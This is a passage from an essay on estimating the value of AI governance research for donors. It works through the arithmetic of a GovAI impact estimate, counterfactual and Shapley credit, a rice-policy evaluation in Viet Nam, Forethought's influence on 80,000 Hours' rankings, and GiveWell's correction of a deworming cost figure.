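| GovAI's improvement, in points | 5 | 0.1 to 10 | 1 | 2.6 |
| **Product, in basis points** | **16.2** | **0.06 to 21** | **1.1** | **5.2** |

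Sempere reported 0.52%, or 52 basis points. The recalculated mean is 0.052%, so he almost certainly misplaced the decimal point by one place. A few lines later he valued GovAI's work using a third figure, 0.72%, which is about 14 times the recalculated mean, without showing where it came from.

He noticed that 52 was about six times his earlier 8.1 and said nobody should be surprised if such estimates vary by a factor of ten. That fairly describes the uncertainty, but it also gave him a reason not to look for a mistake. With the arithmetic corrected, the ranges give a figure about a third as large as the single numbers do.

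The estimate fell from 16.2 to 5.2 because Sempere's new ranges had lower means, especially the one for GovAI's improvement, which dropped from 5 points to 2.6. He noted in his code that he had changed his mind about this input while writing the range. A reader could easily miss the size of the change, because 5 is almost exactly halfway between the ends of the new range, 0.1 and 10. Using distributions had little to do with the fall. When inputs are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so ranges whose means were the original four numbers would have given 16.2 again.

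Single numbers can still give a misleading estimate if they are typical values, such as medians, instead of averages. Multiplying the four medians gives 1.1 basis points, about a fifth of the mean. Under Sempere's ranges, there is about an 80% chance that the true figure is below 5.2 basis points, and the remaining 20% accounts for most of the expected value.

In *Use distributions to more parsimoniously estimate impact* (2022), Sempere urged GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to adopt ranges. He argued that ranges can change the final answer, show which parts of a calculation matter most and let donors take account of their own attitude to risk. One reader of the GovAI post objected that ranges made the work slower and more error-prone, and that it was unclear what a probability distribution over a probability meant. The reader asked whether, if a line of research has an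 80% chance of being useless, the estimator should multiply the whole range by 0.2 or widen it towards zero. Sempere replied that it depends on the purpose. To show how the impact might turn out, the estimator should combine the useless and useful cases in one distribution, but the mean of that distribution is enough for the expected value.

A donor who wants only an expected value can therefore multiply four carefully chosen means by hand. In this example, ranges are more useful for finding the weakest input than for calculating the expected value.

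### The number with the least behind it

Doubling any of the four inputs doubles the product, so each input's importance depends on how far it might be wrong. Moving an input from the bottom of Sempere's range to the top multiplies the result by 1.25 for DeepMind's role, 5 for Britain, 30 for the date of AGI and 100 for GovAI's improvement.

When independent lognormal inputs are multiplied, their σ² values add, so their spreads can be compared as shares of the total. GovAI's improvement accounts for about 60% of the total, the date of AGI for about 33%, Britain for 7%, and DeepMind for almost nothing. A donor with one day for research therefore has little reason to use it checking whether DeepMind's 90% should be 85%.

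Sempere called the five-point improvement the key number. He based it mostly on Dafoe's appointment as DeepMind's head of long-term strategy and governance, which matched the part of GovAI's theory that involves having people in place to carry out safety strategies. He called the method "very crude" and could imagine a better estimate anywhere from under half a point to more than five. At half a point, the original calculation gives 1.6 basis points.

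Dafoe's job title is evidence that somebody at DeepMind valued his expertise, but it provides very little evidence about whether his advice would change a decision about AGI, or how much that would improve the outcome. The other three inputs at least concern events that outsiders will be able to observe.

Sempere applied prices of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. At those prices, even the corrected figure of 5.2 basis points was worth $520 million to $5.2 billion, far more than GovAI's budget, so GovAI looked like an excellent use of money. But the figure covers GovAI's efforts as a whole, so a new donor can't tell from it what the next million dollars would add.

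### The routes left out

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had commented on a draft, thought the estimate was too optimistic. He wrote that he trusted it "even less than most BOTECs" because it did not directly model field-building, through which he expected GovAI to have most of its impact. He believed GovAI expected the same.

Sempere said he disagreed with Lifland most on this point. He repeated his argument about Dafoe's job and concluded that the estimate was rough but still meaningful.

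Sempere's reply is partly convincing. Dafoe's field-building model predicts that governance researchers will be placed inside leading AI laboratories, so the calculation does include some field-building, but only one placement at one company. If one of GovAI's many alumni elsewhere helped to prevent a disaster at an American laboratory, the calculation would leave that out, because it covers only AGI that DeepMind builds in Britain before 2030.

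Sempere's own numbers imply a 96.76% chance that this does not happen. If GovAI's work improved humanity's prospects by an average of just 0.2 percentage points across all those other futures, that would be worth 19.4 basis points, more than the entire original estimate. Lifland could therefore be right both that the calculation is far too generous about DeepMind and that it misses most of what GovAI does.

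Some of the missing routes do not involve any single laboratory. Sempere's chain suits what Dafoe calls the superintelligence perspective, in which the priority is to help whichever group is likely to build a vastly superior AI. Dafoe gives equal attention to a world of many interacting AI systems, and to AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. For example, better sensors and cyberweapons could make nuclear war more likely, and cheap surveillance could help a totalitarian government last. Research on these dangers might be valuable even if DeepMind never built AGI.

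Dafoe attributes only about 20% of the value to the research product. Multiplying Sempere's result by five to account for the rest would raise it from 16.2 basis points to 81, but his calculation never measured the product's share, so there is no reason to think it represents 20% of the total. In his 2021 review, Sempere had also warned against this kind of scaling because he had found that estimating the measurable part of an organisation's impact, then dividing by its supposed share of the total, led to large errors in practice.

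A better fix is to calculate each major route separately and add the results. The estimator must avoid counting the same success twice, such as when a GovAI alumnus in government and another at an AI company work on the same rule. Each added route also requires more guesses, and people enthusiastic about the research can always think of another route. A donor might reasonably calculate only two or three routes that already have some evidence and describe the others in words.

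### Steps that depend on one another

Probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Sempere's inputs mostly do this. For example, DeepMind's 90% is its chance of being the builder if somebody builds AGI in Britain. On his numbers, its chance of being first anywhere in the world would be 27% (30% × 90%), if it works only in Britain. Multiplying Britain's 30% by this 27% instead of by 90% would count the uncertainty about the country twice and lower the estimate from 16.2 basis points to 4.9.

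Ranges introduce another kind of dependence, because the same developments might affect more than one input. Fast technical progress, for example, would make early AGI more likely and leave advisers less time to influence a laboratory's plans. Sempere's program draws a value for each input separately, so it treats the timing of AGI as unrelated to how much GovAI could achieve.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of AGI before 2030 is equally likely to be 4% or 20%, and that GovAI's improvement is equally likely to be 1 point or 9 points. The averages are still 12% and 5 points, and the figures for Britain and DeepMind stay at 30% and 90%.

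| How the two inputs are related | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| Early AGI goes with a small improvement | 7.6 basis points |
| They are unrelated | 16.2 basis points |
| Early AGI goes with a large improvement | 24.8 basis points |

The highest result is more than three times the lowest, although each input's average is the same in all three cases. A donor who sees only the four averages cannot tell which case applies.

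Dependence also affects how wide the final range should be. Multiplying the four low ends of Sempere's ranges gives 0.008 basis points, and multiplying the four high ends gives 150. The recalculation's range of 0.06 to 21 is far narrower because independent inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high at once. If the inputs did rise and fall together, perhaps because one person's optimism about AI governance affected every guess, the wider range would be the right one.

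The practical remedy is to identify what might change two inputs at once and estimate those cases separately. For GovAI, that could mean one calculation for fast AI progress and another for slow progress, each with its own estimate of the improvement and weighted by its probability.

### Which inputs events have overtaken

Sempere's 12% for AGI before 2030 now looks much too low. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They also expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. These milestones differ from Sempere's definition of AGI, but they are at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI.

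Replacing only the 12% with 35% to 65%, which would raise the original estimate to between 47 and 88 basis points, would be a mistake because the case for Britain has weakened. Google merged DeepMind with its own research unit, Google Brain, so the laboratory is no longer a mainly British organisation that could build AGI only in London. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, describes the change as a shift of leadership from London to California.

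London still matters to the company. Google's *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross* calls the city's campus a key hub for AI development and says its offices will house thousands of staff who help build products such as Gemini. But a fall in Britain's share from 30% to about 7% would cancel out a rise in the chance of early AGI from 12% to 50%. A new estimate would be better if it left out the country and used the probability that Google DeepMind builds AGI first, wherever its staff work.

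The 90% chance that a British AGI would come from DeepMind is less of a problem, since it had little effect on the result. Dafoe also stayed at the company, and 80,000 Hours later introduced him in an interview as Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance. This supports Sempere's guess that he would be in a position to help. It doesn't show how much he could change, and the new leadership is a reason to reconsider that. A grant made at the end of 2026 also has only about three years to have an effect before 2030, compared with about eight for work done in 2022.

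A donor redoing the calculation could use AI forecasters for some of it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as whether an event will happen by a certain date. About a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs, and experts think they still trail the best human forecasters on these. Sempere's inputs for Britain and DeepMind are conditional questions.

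GovAI's improvement is harder still to estimate, because even an accurate conditional forecast would not measure it. If the AI companies that hire governance researchers are the ones that already care about safety, good outcomes would be more common at companies that employ GovAI's alumni, even if the alumni changed nothing.

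## Working out what the research itself changed

Sempere's estimate of five percentage points for GovAI depends on what would have happened without GovAI. For research of this kind, the plausible answers often differ so much that whether the work was worth its cost depends on which one is right.

### What better information is worth

Because strategy research works through other people's decisions, a donor can price it as information. The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision with better knowledge:

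value of information = expected value of the best choice with the information − expected value of the best choice without it

Suppose a foundation spends $5 million a year on AI safety. A research group offers to study whether the money could do more elsewhere. There is a 10% chance that its report will persuade the foundation to switch to work that is three times as valuable, and a 90% chance that the foundation will carry on as before. If the foundation would otherwise have made the same switch two years later, the expected gain is:

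0.10 × $5 million × (3 − 1) × 2 years = $2 million

The 3 becomes a 2 because the money was already doing some good. The answer is in dollars of ordinary spending, so the report should do as much good as giving the foundation's existing grantees an extra $2 million. If the report costs $1 million, it is a better use of the money than giving that amount to those grantees.

But if the foundation would have switched after only three months anyway, the gain is $0.25 million, and the donor would do four times as much good by giving the $1 million to the existing grantees. The report breaks even if it brings the switch forward by exactly one year. Whether the same report is a better use of the money than the grants therefore depends on a guess about when the foundation would have switched without it.

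The verdict also depends on what else the donor could do with the money. If the donor already knows of work three times as valuable as ordinary spending, giving $1 million directly to that work is worth $3 million of ordinary spending. The report would have to bring the switch forward by three years to match that.

The risk of bad advice also lowers the figure. If the foundation is persuaded but there is a one-in-five chance that the new work is worthless, the average gain per dollar falls from 2 to 1.4, and the two-year figure from $2 million to $1.4 million.

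Research can be worth paying for even when it changes no decisions. Rethink Priorities' *GHD Impact Update* describes a review of evidence, including the group's own research, that made GiveWell more confident that it was overstating the lives its programmes save by perhaps only 10%. If GiveWell therefore left its grants unchanged, the finding did not redirect any money. But before the review there was some chance that the error would turn out to be 50%, and avoiding bad grants in that case could have justified the cost. Although a group listing its achievements afterwards should not count reassurance as a changed decision, an estimate made in advance should include that chance.

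### Sooner or never

Rethink Priorities built a fuller version of this calculation for its own work and explains it in *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders*. In one global health example, a report has a 90% chance of recommending a change and the funder has a 30% chance of following the recommendation, so the overall chance is 27%. After adjusting for that chance, the researchers expect to redirect about $257,000 a year.

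The funder currently pays $1,000 for each year of healthy life it saves, and the report points to work that costs $100 per year. The redirected money would save 2,565 years instead of 257. A small allowance for mistaken advice reduces the gain to 2,262 years. The project costs about $115,000, which pays two and a half people for eight weeks and one person for three months to find a funder willing to listen. That is about $50 per year of healthy life, as good as the charities GiveWell recommends, whose cost Rethink Priorities estimates at $50 to $100 per year.

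This assumes that the funder would have found the better work a year later anyway. If it would have taken two years, the cost halves to $25. If it would have taken three months, the cost rises to about $200, which is two to four times the cost of giving to GiveWell's charities.

Rethink Priorities calls the number of years extremely difficult to estimate, and warns against taking even the funder's own account literally. It suspects that most of its projects would have happened within a year or two without it, while a few might not have happened for 10 or 20 years. Those few long delays raise the average well above the typical delay. If nine ideas in ten would have appeared one year later, and the tenth 15 years later, the average delay is 2.4 years. A group that used the typical figure of one year would claim less than half the impact it should.

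Research can be credited with everything an idea leads to if the idea would never otherwise have appeared, but only with the effects of having it sooner if someone else would have had it later. In AI strategy, having an idea slightly sooner can sometimes matter just as much. Suppose a government will decide in two years who may command its military AI systems, and is unlikely to reopen the question. If an idea would otherwise have appeared in three years, it would have missed the decision, so publishing it now is almost as valuable as producing one that would never have appeared. If it would have appeared next year, publishing it now only gives officials longer to prepare. A donor should therefore ask whether somebody else would have had the idea before the decision it was needed for.

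The model can also help donors choose between research groups. The gain depends on how much a funder improves, and a poor funder often has more room to improve than a good one. In an example about animal welfare, moving a funder from $20 to $10 per unit of benefit costs $1.64 per unit gained. Moving a better funder from $6 to $5 costs $2.46 per unit gained, although that funder ends up twice as effective as the first.

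This method suits strategy research less well, because it was designed for reports that compare one way of spending money with another. Rethink Priorities admits that it cannot easily score work on more basic questions. It suggests that a sceptic could treat such work as worthless and add its cost to that of the projects that can be scored. For a group like Forethought, which mostly works on basic questions, the result would be a large cost and very little counted benefit.

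### Rice quotas in Viet Nam

By the late 1990s, economists had published hundreds of estimates of the returns to crop research, but hardly any of the returns to their own advice. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) in Washington tried to fill the gap with a series of studies of its own work. Its evaluators disagreed about how far these studies should go. James Garrett and Yassir Islam, who had studied the institute's part in the abolition of ration shops in Pakistan, thought a direct link between research and policy was too hard to establish, so they wanted evaluations to cover only what the researchers produced, how they worked and what might come of the work. James Ryan, an agricultural economist whom IFPRI hired as an outside evaluator, replied that an institute also had to show what happened after a policy decision if it wanted to keep its funding.

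In *Assessing the Impact of Rice Policy Changes in Viet Nam*, Ryan (1999) tried to work out what IFPRI's research had changed. Viet Nam limited its rice exports and restricted trade between its regions, partly because it feared shortages. From 1995 to 1997 IFPRI surveyed more than 3,000 farmers, traders, millers and state enterprises and built a computer model of the country's food markets. In the model, looser controls raised farm prices without leaving the poor short of food. In early 1997 the government raised the export quota to 3.5 million tons and lifted the internal restrictions.

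Ryan interviewed about 35 people who had worked on the project or had a stake in its results. Fourteen said the reforms came earlier because of IFPRI's work, and none said the opposite. Nobody claimed IFPRI was the only influence. Few would say how much earlier the reforms came, and their answers ranged from at least six months to more than two years. Ryan therefore used one year as a conservative figure and two years as an optimistic one.

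He then ran IFPRI's model with the quotas Viet Nam actually adopted, and again with the same quotas adopted one or two years later. He counted the difference in national income as IFPRI's contribution. The research cost less than $1 million.

| What IFPRI gets credit for | Gain to Viet Nam (1995 value) | Gain per dollar of research |
|---|---|---|
| Reform one year sooner | $45 million | $56 |
| Reform two years sooner | $91 million | $114 |
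| All gains from the reform to 2000 | $222 million | about $280 |
| All gains from the reform to 2020 | $966 million | about $1,200 |

Ryan credited IFPRI only with the first two rows. The last row would be right if, without the research, Viet Nam would have kept its old controls until 2020, which is very hard to believe. The country had been opening its rice trade since 1989, and the World Bank and other foreign advisers were also working on economic reform there. Crediting the research with causing the reform, rather than bringing it forward, would have multiplied the conservative estimate by more than 20.

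The number of months matters little here. If the gain shrinks in proportion to the time saved, the project would have paid for itself even if it had brought the reform forward by only about a week. The verdict on the invented foundation depended on timing because its report had only a 10% chance of changing anything and cost half of what it might gain at best. IFPRI's project cost very little compared with the national income at stake, and the reform had already happened when Ryan evaluated it.

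Other parts of the study are less secure. IFPRI apparently chose this project for evaluation because it looked like a success. Ryan's interpreter in Viet Nam had been one of the project's main local partners, although Ryan was satisfied that this did not bias the answers. He also credited IFPRI with a gain of $16 million in 1996, although its team did not begin its workshops and seminars on the results until October of that year. When he removed all effects before 1997, his figures fell by between 18% and 23%.

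Some people suggested that the Asian Development Bank, which paid for the research, had made looser controls a condition of a loan. Ryan could not confirm this, and Vietnamese officials gave him a different impression. If the loan did have that condition, the reform might have followed the bank's timetable whatever IFPRI found.

The model is also a problem, because IFPRI used it to advise the government and Ryan used a later version to value that advice. If the model exaggerated the benefits of free trade, it made the advice look better both times. Ryan acknowledged this circularity. The modellers had already changed some assumptions in response to reviewers' comments, and their original version gave gains more than twice as large.

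An evaluator of AI strategy research could copy the interviews and the cautious treatment of timing. But rice has a market price, and IFPRI had surveyed thousands of people who traded it. Nobody has a comparable model of how much a rule against AI-enabled coups is worth each year, so a donor who learned that research had brought such a rule forward by 12 months still couldn't calculate a rate of return.

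### When several people can claim the same result

Suppose a researcher writes a report, an adviser explains it to a minister, and the minister changes a policy. The change is worth $3 million and needed all three of them, so each can truthfully say that the whole $3 million depended on their work. If all three put this figure in their annual reports, they will claim a total of $9 million.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids this by dividing the total among the contributors. Each person's share is the average of what they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. Three people can join in six orders. In every order, the first two add nothing and the last adds $3 million, because all three are needed. Each person comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third, or $1 million.

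Counterfactual credit can also be too small. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently at about the same time. If either man had not existed, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Shapley values instead give each man half the credit. The same applies when two think tanks publish the same good idea in the same month.

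| Who was needed | Value of the result | Counterfactual credit for each | Shapley value for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three people | $3 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Either of two people | $3 million | $0 | $1.5 million |

Sempere thinks people would do more good if they maximised their Shapley values. He imagines 20 people who can either join a project worth 100 units, which needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. Someone who expects the other 19 to join can claim a counterfactual impact of 100 by joining too, so all 20 may join and produce 100 units in total. Each person's Shapley value from the joint project is 5, so people maximising their Shapley values would choose the separate projects and produce 200.

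Another essay, *Cooperative or competitive altruism*, goes further and calls the Shapley value the indisputably correct way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. But using it can lead a donor to make the wrong choice. Suppose a foundation is certain to pay for a report worth $6 million. A smaller donor could offer to pay for the same report or fund a different one, worth $2 million, that nobody else will fund. Either funder could pay for the first report alone, so the donor's Shapley value for it is half of $6 million, or $3 million, which is more than the $2 million for the second. But the donor would add nothing by paying for the first report, since it will appear anyway.

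A donor deciding where to give next needs counterfactual credit, which measures what their donation will change, as long as they correctly predict what everyone else will do. The Shapley value divides credit among people who have already produced something together, so that their shares don't add up to more than the total. A prize committee needs this, as does a funder adding up the reported achievements of 20 grantees.

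Counterfactual reasoning can still lead to bad decisions when several donors decide at once. Suppose a policy is worth $3 million, and the researcher, the adviser and the minister's office must each spend $1.5 million to get it. Each expects to get back twice what it spends, but together they would spend $4.5 million to gain $3 million. They should discuss it first and agree not to fund it. But if two of them have already spent their money and cannot get it back, the third is right to spend $1.5 million to complete the project.

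Donors also have a reason to wait. Open Philanthropy has described a dilemma in which Alice and Bob are each willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap. If Alice learns of Bob's plan, she can leave the charity to him and support something else, and Bob can do the same if he learns of hers. Neither has much reason to be honest about their plans, and the charity may wait a long time for its money.

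Shapley values also have a practical weakness, because they depend on how finely the evaluator divides the contributors. In one of Sempere's examples, an Indian state provides vaccinations and a charity sends reminders that lead another 500,000 people to get vaccinated. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets half the credit, or 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets an eleventh, or about 45,000, for the same work.

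### Forethought and the 80,000 Hours ranking

Part of Forethought's claim to have influenced 80,000 Hours' new ranking of the world's problems is easy to confirm. 80,000 Hours noted in the first version of its article *AI-enabled power grabs* that the article was largely based on Forethought's paper about coups. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher who co-wrote the paper, later wrote the longer article on extreme power concentration, a problem that now ranks second on the list, behind AI systems that seek power for themselves.

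Without Forethought, then, the articles would have been different, but it is less clear how long the ranking would have stayed the same. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) shows that in October 2024 the charity was already working on, or considering, articles about further problems that advanced AI might cause. It had also listed "stable totalitarianism" as an emerging challenge. According to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), the article on stable totalitarianism "covered similar ground" to the new one, which concentrated on the scenarios that seemed most severe and urgent. This looks more like moving an existing concern up the ranking and reframing it than discovering a new one.

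Other people also influenced the list. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours wrote that it had reordered the list to match the current views of researchers who study global catastrophic risks. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar thanked nine people for their help, only some of whom were from Forethought.

Forethought may also deserve more credit than this. On its ranking page, 80,000 Hours calls AI-enabled power grabs a completely new field with only a handful of people working on it, so nobody else may have been ready to write a persuasive paper that year. Anywhere from three months to two years of credit seems plausible.

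Better evidence than anyone's recollection probably exists in surveys that 80,000 Hours does not publish. Arden Koehler, who had the final say on the ranking, wrote in a reply to *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* that the process involved surveying staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, starting from the old list and making a judgement without a formula. If 80,000 Hours ran one survey shortly before the coups paper and another shortly after, the answers could show whether the advisers changed their minds at that point or had already been moving in that direction.

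A donor would next need to know how many people chose different work because of the ranking. 80,000 Hours had 6.6 million website visits in 2024 and holds about 1,400 advice calls a year. By mid-2025 it knew of 142 people who had found positions through its job board in 2024, and its *Half-year update* reports about 181 more placements that the organisation learned of by surveying employers. These totals cover every problem on the list, and some of the people would have found similar jobs without the board.

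Few people have probably moved into work on power concentration. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar counts a few dozen people working on the problem and advises most readers to bear it in mind for now instead of working on it directly, partly because badly executed plans could backfire.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the new ranking leads ten people a year to move into this work who would never have done so otherwise. Each stays for three years, and each year there does as much good as a year and a half in the job they would have had. Then every year by which Forethought brought the ranking forward is worth:

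10 people × 3 years × 0.5 = 15 years of ordinary work

Three months would be worth just under four. The 0.5 is the hardest figure to check, because it assumes the new ranking is right. If a year on power concentration does only 80% as much good as a year in the old job, the world loses six years of work from the same ten people. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that power concentration might turn out to be less pressing than it thought.

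The ranking alone cannot settle this, because 80,000 Hours lists Forethought among the sources it uses to compare problems. Its agreement is good evidence that Forethought's arguments persuaded careful readers, but it isn't independent confirmation that the arguments are correct. A commenter on Forethought's appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, similarly objected that influence within the same research community is not necessarily evidence that anyone has reduced a real risk.

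Several contributors would still have to share the credit. Somebody who changes careers may need Forethought's idea, 80,000 Hours' article and a grant to live on, and must also decide to move. A Coefficient Giving employee replied to Hadshar's announcement by inviting people with plans in this area to apply for money to change careers. If all four contributions were necessary, Forethought, 80,000 Hours, Coefficient and the person could each claim the whole effect, but each one's Shapley value would be a quarter of it. A donor who read all three organisations' annual reports could easily count the same career three times.

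Some of the effect may not have happened yet. In *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking*, Good Ventures notes that work in an emerging field may have direct effects only years later, and that these can be hard to attribute to any one project. For now, a donor could reasonably accept that Forethought changed what 80,000 Hours published, assume that the change came between three months and two years earlier than it otherwise would have, and not put a number on the effect on the world.

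### What the next dollar adds

Even a perfect figure for the ranking would only give the average effect of money that Forethought has already spent, and the next dollar may do more or less. For example, *GWWC’s 2025 impact evaluation* estimates that Giving What We Can produced $16 million in value for effective charities in 2025 at a cost of $2.3 million, or about $7 for each dollar spent. A new donor cannot assume that the next dollar will also produce $7, because the people who are easiest to persuade may already have pledged.

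The average also depends on which costs it includes. IFPRI's rice project returned $56 for each dollar on the conservative estimate. But donors had given IFPRI $108 million between 1975 and 1995, and the project's estimated $45 million in benefits covers only 42% of that. Ryan rightly presented this as an impressive result for less than 1% of the institute's spending, but the rest of its work also had to produce benefits for IFPRI as a whole to be worth its cost. A donor who expects the next project to return $56 per dollar is assuming that IFPRI can pick its successes in advance.

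Forethought's next researchers will produce different work from the coups paper. Its plans for 2026 included more work on coups, as well as work on the character of AI systems, deals with AIs and the governance of space. The first paper on a neglected danger may be worth far more than the fifth. But follow-up work could be worth more than the original if the original persuaded people that there was a problem and the follow-up tells them what to do about it. The success with 80,000 Hours is a reason to trust the team's judgement, but it doesn't show whether the next work will be worth more or less than the first paper.

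A donor also has to ask what would happen to Forethought without the gift. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who distributes money through Manifund, supported the group in late 2025, when it had raised $5.2 million in 12 months. He thought large donors were unlikely to fill its funding gap, but he did not consider his grant "critical or deeply counterfactual". He expected it to extend the group's financial reserves and give it more confidence to grow. He gave partly because he thought donors should not insist on giving only when no one else will.

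Whether something would have happened later or never matters for money as well as ideas. Suppose a donor gives Forethought an extra $1 million to employ three more people for a year. If nobody else would have provided the money, the gift adds three person-years of work. If another donor would have provided it three months later, the three people start three months sooner and the gift adds about nine person-months, but it also leaves the other donor with $1 million to spend elsewhere.

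That second effect can be the larger one. In an example that Sempere discusses, a charity spends $1 million on bednets, and a government agency that would have contributed $500,000 spends its money on something half as valuable. Without the charity, there would still have been $500,000 of nets, but the agency's other project, worth $250,000, wouldn't have happened. The charity's counterfactual impact is therefore $1 million minus $500,000 plus $250,000, or $750,000. If the agency's other project had been as valuable as bednets, the charity's impact would have been the full $1 million. Before giving to Forethought, a donor could ask its other funders how they would spend their money if Forethought no longer needed it.

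## Testing the result and correcting it

Before relying on a figure such as $5 million per basis point, a donor should redo the arithmetic, vary each input, estimate the result by a second method and ask somebody else to estimate it too. The donor should then correct for selection and noise. This correction involves the most mathematics, but it comes last because it cannot fix simple errors such as a misplaced decimal point.

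### A hundredfold error about worms

Sempere's estimate for GovAI had only four inputs but still contained arithmetic slips. Far better-funded projects make them too. In 2006, *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a large reference work on global health, put the cost of treating children for intestinal worms at $3.41 per year of healthy life. Its partners included the World Bank and the World Health Organization, the Gates Foundation had given $3.5 million towards it, and the chapter on worms had 18 authors. At that price, deworming was the second most cost-effective treatment in the work. An article in The Lancet and several charity evaluators, including GiveWell, cited the figure.

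By 2011 GiveWell had begun to doubt it, partly because another study had arrived at $280. It wrote to six scholars over several months before it obtained the spreadsheet behind the figure. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* lists five mistakes. Nearly all the benefit came from curing one symptom of one infection, a mental impairment in children with roundworm, and three of the mistakes exaggerated it:

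- The spreadsheet treated every child at risk of the impairment as having it, when only about 5% did. This overstated the number of cases 20 times.
- It took a number of cases per million children and applied it to about 209,000 children, which overstated the share affected by a further factor of five.
- An official table had swapped the severity of the impairment with that of a blocked intestine. On a scale where death counts as 1, the impairment scored 0.463 instead of 0.024.

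The other two mistakes concerned whipworm. Once the first three were out of the way, correcting these made deworming look better again.

| Version of the estimate | Cost per year of healthy life |
|---|---|
| As published | $3.41 |
| With the severity of the roundworm impairment corrected | $23.92 |
| With the number of cases and the severity of whipworm also corrected | $529 |
| With the duration of whipworm symptoms also corrected | $326 |
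| With lasting effects added | $138 |

The fully corrected figure, $326, is about 96 times the published one. The authors of the original estimate confirmed the main errors.

Multiplying out the spreadsheet's figures would have exposed the problem. They implied that 22% of Latin America's 110 million children aged 5 to 14 had an impairment with a severity of 0.463, which comes to 11.2 million years of healthy life lost each year. A companion volume put the worldwide loss from roundworm, at all ages, at 915,000 years. Redoing the arithmetic should therefore include converting intermediate numbers into totals that can be compared with a known quantity.

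When GiveWell first wrote to the spreadsheet's creator, it had found only four of the five errors and had itself miscalculated the lasting effects. It did not conclude that deworming was a poor use of money. Its best guess at the time was $30 to $80, well above the published figure but well below the corrected one.

### Why the error lasted five years

Shortly afterwards, GiveWell argued in *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* that such estimates have three faults. They are too simple: this one used a single cost per child for the whole world and took the effectiveness of each drug from a single paper. They are too sensitive, so one wrong input can change the answer sevenfold. Nobody checks them against reality. A specialist in worms would have seen at once that the impairment was less common and less severe than the estimate assumed, but the specialists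 did not read the spreadsheet. In most fields a bad calculation eventually produces a strange result that somebody notices, but GiveWell wrote that people in aid can go on using a wrong figure indefinitely.

Fixing the first two faults makes the third worse. An estimate with separate costs for each country and several sources for each input would be less crude and less fragile, but even fewer specialists would have the time or skill to follow it. The GovAI estimate has the same problem on a much smaller scale, because adding a calculation for each missing route would make it cover more, but fewer people would check it.

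GiveWell leaned towards spending less effort on such estimates. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, argued for spending more. He said that $3.5 million for research on what works is tiny compared with the billions donors spend on aid, and that a similar sum would pay for independent teams to look for errors in the existing figures. GiveWell replied that this would remove most of the plain errors but would not resolve the dilemma. The philosopher Nick Beckstead added that none of this was a reason to avoid making a rough first estimate in areas where nobody has made one, such as lobbying or existential risk, and GiveWell agreed.

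GiveWell could compare the spreadsheet with counts of sick children, but strategy research has no such counts, so the donor has to rely more on the remaining checks.

### Varying each input

The donor can vary one input at a time across its plausible range, as with the GovAI estimate. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) gives input ranges for a bednet grant in Uganda, which GiveWell estimates to be 18 times as good as handing out the same money in cash. Each range covers the middle half of what GiveWell thinks plausible. The last column assumes that the result changes in proportion to each input.

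| Input | Best guess | Range | Result if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria death rate among under-fives | 0.6% | 0.3% to 0.9% | 9 to 27 times cash |
| Discount for effects on other funders' spending | 33% | 14% to 58% | 11 to 23 times cash |
| Share of malaria deaths that nets prevent | 51% | 45% to 58% | 16 to 20 times cash |

Although this is one of the best-studied programmes in the world, the input tested in randomised trials affects this estimate least, and the guess about other funders affects it more. In an estimate for strategy research, nearly every input resembles that guess.

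The donor should then ask whether any plausible change would reverse the decision. The invented AI safety law, for example, narrowly passes Sempere's stricter test of $5.4 million per basis point. If its chance of passing without the grant is 4% instead of 3%, the cost doubles to $10 million per basis point and the law fails the test. Nobody can tell 3% from 4% for such an event, so the donor should treat the law as a borderline case.

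Checking a model's inputs can also reveal implausible values. GiveWell found that its model cut the estimated benefit of mosquito nets by 59% in Chad to account for insecticide resistance, but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. GiveWell had averaged each country's resistance test results, which ranged from 0% to 100% in many countries, and it now thinks most of the difference was noise.

### A second route

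GiveWell obtained the deworming spreadsheet because it had tried to reach the answer another way. It asked a volunteer, Jonah Sinick, to build his own estimate from the studies the scholars had recommended. His early result was much higher than $3.41, which made little sense if both calculations used the same evidence. The scholars then sent their spreadsheet.

Sinick's final figure was $82.54, compared with $138 for GiveWell's corrected version. He assumed that treating a child costs 8.5 cents, while the original authors assumed 22.5 cents. Using his cost in GiveWell's version would lower its figure to about $52, so his other inputs must have been less favourable to deworming. Two separate estimates rarely agree, but a donor who can trace the difference to particular inputs knows which ones to check.

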